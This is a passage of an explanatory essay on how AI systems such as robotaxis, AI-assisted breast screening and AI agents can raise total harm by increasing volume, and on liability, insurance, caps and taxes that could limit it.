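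Replacing human drivers can also shift harm to other people. Driverless crashes look milder partly because some of the cars have nobody inside to get hurt. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo argues that empty cars can't explain most of its advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent. This is a good argument about the number of crashes, but if empty cars drive many extra miles, they add risk for pedestrians and other drivers while the owner stays at home.

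The worst failures may be too rare to have appeared yet. At the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, drivers would have about five fatal crashes in 220 million miles. City Journal counts two for Waymo over that distance, neither of which killed anyone in the Waymo. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of two or fewer, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a firm conclusion about deaths. A fleet also shares its software, so one faulty update could affect many cars at once. If an update caused 841 injury crashes, it would cancel out all the injury crashes Waymo estimates it has prevented so far.

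Finally, counting harm leaves out the benefits of the new work. In the Sacramento experiment, vehicle travel grew by the largest percentage in households whose members had difficulty getting around and in those that had depended less on cars. For a blind person who can now visit a friend without asking for a lift, an extra trip may be well worth a small risk.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Nobody randomly assigns people to human or robot taxis, so the comparisons above can't rule out every difference between the two. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk and medium-risk X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

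In a screening trial reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group screened without AI. False alarms affected 1.5 per cent of women with AI and 1.4 per cent without. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some of them might never have caused trouble. A more useful measure of harm is the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next and include those that the screening missed. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to test whether AI made screening appreciably worse, and found that AI did not.

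In this trial, AI mostly replaced human work by taking the place of the second reader for most women. It also gave radiologists who read alone extra information, because they could see its marks. It didn't create new work, because each group had a fixed number of women. A radiologist still read every X-ray, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if AI worked without one.

Hospitals could use the time the radiologists saved to screen more women. The false-alarm rate was roughly the same with and without AI, so the break-even ratio for false alarms is about 1, and nearly any extra screening would raise their total. More screening would also find more cancers early. The value of the extra scans would depend on who received them, so it can't be judged from the number of false alarms alone.

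### Why one crash can end a safer programme

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In September 2023 a study reported that they were to blame for 94 per cent fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers were. About a week later a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company took all its driverless cars off the road, and about a year later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

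In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) call a harm a *counterfactual miss* if it wouldn't have happened had a person made the decision. An example is a driverless car injuring someone underneath it when a human driver would presumably have realised that someone was there. Lehner and Yeo argue that such harms weigh heavily on whoever decides to use AI, because people notice them far more often than they notice the harms AI prevents.

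Their main example uses made-up numbers about doctors who read scans with AI. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors find 25 cancers they would have missed without AI, and miss ten they would otherwise have found. A missed cancer usually leads to an investigation, so the hospital learns about eight of the ten. Nobody investigates a correct diagnosis, so on average the hospital learns about only 1% of the 25 successes. In the example, AI more than doubles the value of the diagnoses, but the damage from the known mistakes leaves the hospital slightly worse off than it would be without AI.

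This could lead a company or regulator to abandon a system that reduces total harm, but stopping isn't always a mistake. One driver's bizarre error is little evidence about other drivers, but any Cruise car with the same software might have repeated another's error. California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, so the crash wasn't the only reason for the suspension. The favourable statistics came from a fairly small fleet, so they couldn't rule out rare and severe failures.

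### The cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures and compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of state road safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

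Introducing driverless cars early can save lives, but extra travel can reverse that. Suppose human driving in one region kills 100 people a year, and driverless cars could replace all of it. The cars start 10 per cent safer than people and improve by eight percentage points a year. If mileage stays the same, they save 460 lives in the first ten years. If mileage rises by 60 per cent, they cause 99 additional deaths in the first four years, because they haven't yet become 37.5 per cent safer than people, the threshold for offsetting the extra mileage. They still save 136 lives over the ten years, but the region could have saved 235 by waiting four years.

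That calculation assumes the cars would have improved just as fast during the wait. If developers can learn only from real traffic, waiting four years might postpone the whole improvement. The result therefore depends largely on how much developers can improve the cars through simulations and supervised test drives.

An early start can also provoke a backlash. Suppose a programme would save 100 lives a year for 20 years. Starting a year early saves another 100, but if it raises the chance of a permanent shutdown at the outset by more than about five percentage points, more lives are lost than saved on average. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes were enough to shut down programmes, the other being one in 2018 in which an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Developers who want to save lives therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the average crash rate alone suggests.

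The argument also compares driverless cars with current human driving. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg CityLab, doubts that rules that slow the rollout of driverless cars are in effect killing people. Lower speed limits, better street design and automatic braking can save lives without driverless cars. As Waymo points out, a city can adopt those measures and also allow robotaxis. But if the city cuts its bus service because of robotaxis, it should count the added deaths against the robotaxis.

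Delaying deployment is hardest to defend when a system has a long record, has a high break-even ratio and mostly does work that people would otherwise have done. Waymo comes close to meeting these conditions on city streets. Most AI agents have no comparable record, and their makers seldom know how often people would have failed at the same tasks or how many of those tasks people would have done without AI.

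## Liability, insurance and limits on total activity

Lawmakers usually try to reduce the harm from a risky technology by requiring people to use it carefully. Economists distinguish the *care level*, or how carefully someone performs each action, from the *activity level*, or how many actions they perform. A speed limit affects how carefully people drive, while a per-mile charge affects how much they drive. More care lowers the failure rate, but total harm can still grow if nobody has a reason to limit volume.

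### Negligence and strict liability

Under a *negligence* rule, someone who causes an accident pays for it only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Under *strict liability*, they pay however careful they were. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence leads people to do too much of a risky activity. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, but they don't pay for those accidents under negligence, so they may take trips that are worth less to them than the risk to others. Similarly, careful taxi firms pay nothing for their remaining accidents and competition keeps fares down to running costs, so passengers take more rides than they would if fares covered the harm.

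Suppose an operator runs an AI agent that collects prices from small shops' websites. The agent occasionally sends too many requests and crashes a site, which costs the shop $1,000. The operator can install a limiter that slows the agent down, and can also pay someone to watch it.

| Precaution | Cost per job | Expected harm per job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Limiter | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
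| Limiter and a person watching | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

The limiter alone gives the lowest total, so a court that knew these figures would judge that an operator who used it had been careful. Suppose there are 100,000 possible jobs a month, worth between nothing and $1 each to the operator, spread evenly across that range. Under negligence, the operator installs the limiter and runs every job worth more than 10 cents, which means 90,000 jobs and $36,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, each job costs the operator 50 cents, so it runs only 50,000 jobs, with $20,000 of expected harm. The 40,000 extra jobs under negligence are worth $12,000 to the operator but cost $20,000 in precautions and expected harm.

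The next table repeats the calculation for an agent that crashes sites twice as often and one that crashes them half as often, both with the limiter.

| Expected harm per job | Jobs under negligence | Total harm | Jobs under strict liability | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 90,000 | $72,000 | 10,000 | $8,000 |
| $0.40 | 90,000 | $36,000 | 50,000 | $20,000 |
| $0.20 | 90,000 | $18,000 | 70,000 | $14,000 |

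Under negligence, each improvement halves total harm because volume doesn't change. Under strict liability, the improvement from 80 to 40 cents more than doubles total harm, because having to pay for damage had kept the operator's volume down. Total harm is still lower under strict liability at every stage.

Courts could in principle treat an excessive volume of activity as negligent. Shavell thinks they avoid this because they seldom know enough to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Negligence has the same weakness for anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safety technology. An AI company could take every accepted precaution and still spend too little on making its next model more reliable.

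### Where strict liability falls short

Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as the use of explosives. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts are wrong to require the activity to be uncommon. Under that requirement, a dangerous AI agent might be subject to strict liability while only a few firms used it, but not once it was widely used and doing far more harm in total.

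Strict liability also works poorly when the people responsible can't pay. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a firm with $100,000 of assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm can lose only its assets, so it expects to pay $1,000. One remedy is to charge the firm a $10,000 tax in advance, which it could afford. Another is to make a richer company liable if it has some control over the risk. If an AI company had to pay for the damage its customers' agents did, it would have a reason to cut off careless operators. This would also lead to more lawsuits, and AI companies would put more effort into investigating their customers.

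Liability also requires victims to know whom to sue, and a shop may never find out whose agent crashed its website. Where harm is hard to trace, a tax equal to the expected harm has an advantage over liability, although the government has to estimate that harm beforehand.

Finally, total harm also depends on how much victims do. If pedestrians are fully compensated for accidents, they have less reason to limit how far they walk along dangerous roads. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can get both activity levels right. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, but a payment from one to the other only moves the loss between them. If injurers instead paid the government and victims bore their own losses, both sides would have the right incentive, though this would be hard on the victims.

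### What insurance changes

Insurance replaces a possibly ruinous loss with a known cost, so it can lead people to use AI they would otherwise avoid. Suppose the price-collecting agent also has a one-in-100-million chance per job of causing a $10 million outage at a large retailer. This adds only 10 cents to the expected harm per job, but a cautious owner who could lose the whole business might refuse to run the agent. If an insurer covers all the damage for 50 cents a job, the owner will run the 40,000 jobs worth more than 60 cents. Expected harm rises from zero to $20,000 a month, even though the agent's reliability has not changed.

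An owner with few assets might otherwise run the agent uninsured, because someone else would bear most of the damage. Compulsory insurance at 50 cents a job would lead that owner to run fewer jobs. If an insurer excludes AI losses from ordinary policies, a cautious firm with large assets may use less AI, while a firm with few assets may carry on as before.

How the insurer charges also affects how many jobs the operator runs. Ignoring the rare outage, the agent does 40 cents of expected harm per job. If the insurer charges 40 cents a job, the operator runs 50,000 jobs, the same as under strict liability without insurance. If the insurer instead charges a flat $20,000 a month, enough to cover the expected harm from 50,000 jobs, each extra job costs the operator only 10 cents for the limiter. The operator then runs 90,000 jobs and does $36,000 of expected harm, so the insurer has to raise the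 premium to $36,000 to break even.

The operator is also worse off under the flat premium, making $4,500 a month after paying $36,000, compared with $12,500 if it pays by the job. An operator that can prove how many jobs its agent does should therefore prefer to pay by the job, if counting them is cheap.

An operator charged by volume may still take too little care. If the premium stays at 40 cents a job whether or not the operator uses the limiter, the operator can save 10 cents by removing it, which raises expected harm to $1 a job. Shavell therefore thinks compulsory insurance works best where insurers can observe precautions and charge careless customers more. It may reduce care where they can't, and he notes that governments sometimes ban liability insurance.

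### Evidence from motoring

Most American states made motor insurance compulsory after 1970, at different times. Using data from 1970 to 1998, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that these laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. They estimated that each one-point fall in that share raised road deaths by about 2 per cent, presumably because newly insured drivers had less to fear from an accident.

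Those two figures imply that the laws raised deaths by about 5 per cent. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no consistent change. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. That is plausible, but it makes the 2 per cent estimate less convincing. The estimate also lost statistical significance when they used only the four-year window around each law. They also found that deaths rose by about 6 per cent under no-fault laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, links higher minimums for compulsory insurance to higher death rates.

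The insurance effect seems to come from less careful driving rather than more driving, because the estimate got larger when Cohen and Dehejia allowed for miles driven per person. This is mainly evidence of risk compensation, and it doesn't show that cheaper or wider insurance cover increases volume, the effect proposed for AI in premise 1. Insurance also pays victims who might otherwise get nothing, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out.

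More driving imposes costs on other people. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005) estimated in *The Accident Externality from Driving* that a typical additional driver in California raises other drivers' insurance costs by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year. They found that the cost per additional driver is quite small in states with little traffic.

The cost arises because a collision usually involves two cars. Suppose 100 drivers share the roads, and collisions between each pair cause an average of $1 of damage a year, which the two drivers split. Each driver pays $49.50. A new driver creates 100 new pairs and so $100 of damage, but pays only $50, and the other drivers pay the rest. Marginal Revolution's *Should Californians walk more?* (2006) objects that some drivers would have crashed into somebody that day anyway, and that driving also benefits other people, such as the friends or shops a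 driver visits.

The calculation matters for AI agents that can interfere with one another, as they might in a financial market. If an insurer charges each operator for its own average losses, the premium will cover only part of the harm that an additional agent causes.

Pay-per-mile insurance would reduce driving, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a driver pays $1,000 a year for insurance, covers 12,000 miles and spends 12 cents a mile on fuel. Charging the same premium by the mile would raise the cost per mile from 12 to about 20 cents. If people respond as weakly as Sorrell's transport estimate suggests, with an elasticity near 0.1, they would drive about 5 per cent less, or about 15 per cent less if the elasticity were 0.3.

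### Five ways to limit harm

Suppose an AI service performs 1 million actions a year and fails once in every 100,000, with each failure causing a $10,000 loss. It is expected to fail ten times a year and cause $100,000 of harm. Demand then grows until users want 5 million actions a year at 40 cents each, with a price elasticity of 1.2. The table compares five rules that a government could impose.

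| Rule | Actions | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one failure per 100,000 actions | 5 million | 50 | $500,000 |
| At most ten expected failures a year | 5 million | 10 | $100,000 |
| At most 1 million actions a year | 1 million | 10 | $100,000 |
| A charge of 10 cents per action | 3.8 million | 38 | $380,000 |
| At most $2,000 at stake per action | 5 million | 50 | $100,000 |

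A *maximum failure rate* regulates how careful companies are but not how much their AI is used, so harm grows as fast as use. Its effect also depends on which companies have to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard that applies only to firms adapting an AI model for a particular use can make the final product less safe. The company that develops the underlying AI model spends less on safety because it knows the other firms will have to meet the standard anyway.

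With a *total target*, the permitted failure rate falls as volume grows, as in the European plans for air traffic. The service in the table has to become five times more reliable to reach 5 million actions, and if it can't, it has to stop growing. This rewards reliability, because a company that halves its failure rate can double its volume. But showing that the rate was below one in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure.

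A *cap on volume* is simpler to understand but gives a company no such reward, because a safer service gets no extra actions. A *charge per action* doesn't directly limit the total number of actions. In the table, the charge equals the expected harm, so users drop the actions that are worth less to them than their full cost to everyone. If the charge falls with the failure rate, the company also gains from making the service safer.

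A *limit on stakes* reduces the damage from each failure, much as a trading halt can. The table assumes that nobody gets around the limit. If users split every $10,000 payment into five payments of $2,000, the service would perform 25 million actions, with 250 expected failures and $500,000 of expected harm. A daily limit on the total value an agent can move would be harder to avoid.

### Why a limit per unit may have to tighten

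Nuclear power shows how total risk can grow even when every unit meets the same standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death as unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million. If these were the chances of a fatal accident at each plant, ten plants at the upper limit would average one fatal accident every 1,000 years, and 100 plants would average one every 100 years. To keep the average at one every 1,000 years with 100 plants, regulators would have to tighten the limit to one in 100,000 per plant per year.

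Whether a safety limit should take account of the number of plants depends on whom it protects. Someone who lives beside one plant faces little extra risk from new plants hundreds of miles away, so a fixed limit per plant may be enough for her. A government that must respond to an accident anywhere in the country has more reason to care about the total risk from all plants.

A standard designed for a slower-growing industry could also be too loose for AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would prevent a safe flight and landing. At that rate, all the large commercial jets flown since 1959 would have had about two such failures in total. A company that ran a million AI agents around the clock would reach a billion hours in about six weeks. At the same rate per hour, it should expect nearly nine failures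 a year.

### Thresholds in AI rules

Most safety frameworks from the leading AI companies set no limit on total harm or total use. Ziosi and colleagues report that the frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are "levels of system performance or capability that trigger specific mitigation measures". For example, a company might add safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The threshold applies to each model and stays the same even if ten times as many people use the model. A fixed threshold makes sense if one misuse could cause a catastrophe, because the company then needs strong safeguards from the start. Such a threshold is less suitable for smaller harms that add up.

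Many companies also assess *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds compared with a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If ten successive models are each 5 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the last model is 63 per cent riskier than the original baseline.

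The EU's AI Act also regulates model by model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Volume plays a small part, because the criteria for deciding which other models pose a systemic risk include "the number of registered end-users". Wide use can therefore bring a model under stricter rules, but those rules don't cap total harm or require a lower failure rate each time use doubles.

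A *token tax*, a percentage added to the price of the tokens that AI models process, would act directly on volume. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose one in *Position* for other reasons. They want to protect governments from losing tax revenue as AI replaces workers, and to let countries without AI companies of their own share in the gains. They consider the objection that the tax would hold back the growth in use that falling prices bring, but for someone worried about total harm, that would be a reason to support it.

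The tax is poorly targeted for reducing harm, though. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses, so a bank might pay no tax on its payment agent. A long role-play conversation would be taxed more than a short command that deletes a database. And because the tax is a percentage of the price, it shrinks as tokens get cheaper.

### Objections to limits on totals

A cap can prevent a lot of useful work. The cap in the table stops 4 million actions a year. If each action would have been worth 60 cents to its user, cost 40 cents to run and caused 10 cents of expected harm, the cap prevents a net benefit of 10 cents per action, or $400,000 a year.

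A cap can even increase total harm if people do the work instead. Suppose people take over half of those 4 million actions and fail once in every 20,000. They cause 100 failures a year, while the AI would have caused 40 on all 4 million. Total failures rise from 50 without the cap to 110 with it. A limit on driverless miles could also increase harm if people drove instead, so a sensible total would include both human and AI failures.

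Regulators also have to decide who gets the permitted volume. If they divide it according to past use, they protect established companies from new competitors. An auction would avoid that, but hospitals and charities might be unable to outbid advertisers. Regulators could instead give each company an allowance of expected failures. If two companies are each allowed five a year, one that fails once in 100,000 actions can perform 500,000, while one that fails once in a million can perform 5 million. This favours the safer company, but only if regulators can measure failure rates that low. It also treats minor and serious failures alike unless regulators weight each failure by the loss it causes.

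Measuring volume may be the hardest part. Token counts are a poor substitute for counts of actions, and they are hard to verify. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies could misreport them, and that outsiders can't see some of the tokens a model uses while reasoning. They suggest the cloud companies running the models should check the figures, but admit reliable outside checks don't exist yet. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could avoid being counted.

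Some kinds of volume are much easier to measure than others. Banks already record payments and cars have odometers, so a government could charge for each payment an AI makes or each mile a driverless car travels. Advice is harder to measure, because a chatbot's answer does no harm until someone acts on it, and the company that runs the chatbot may never find out whether anyone did.
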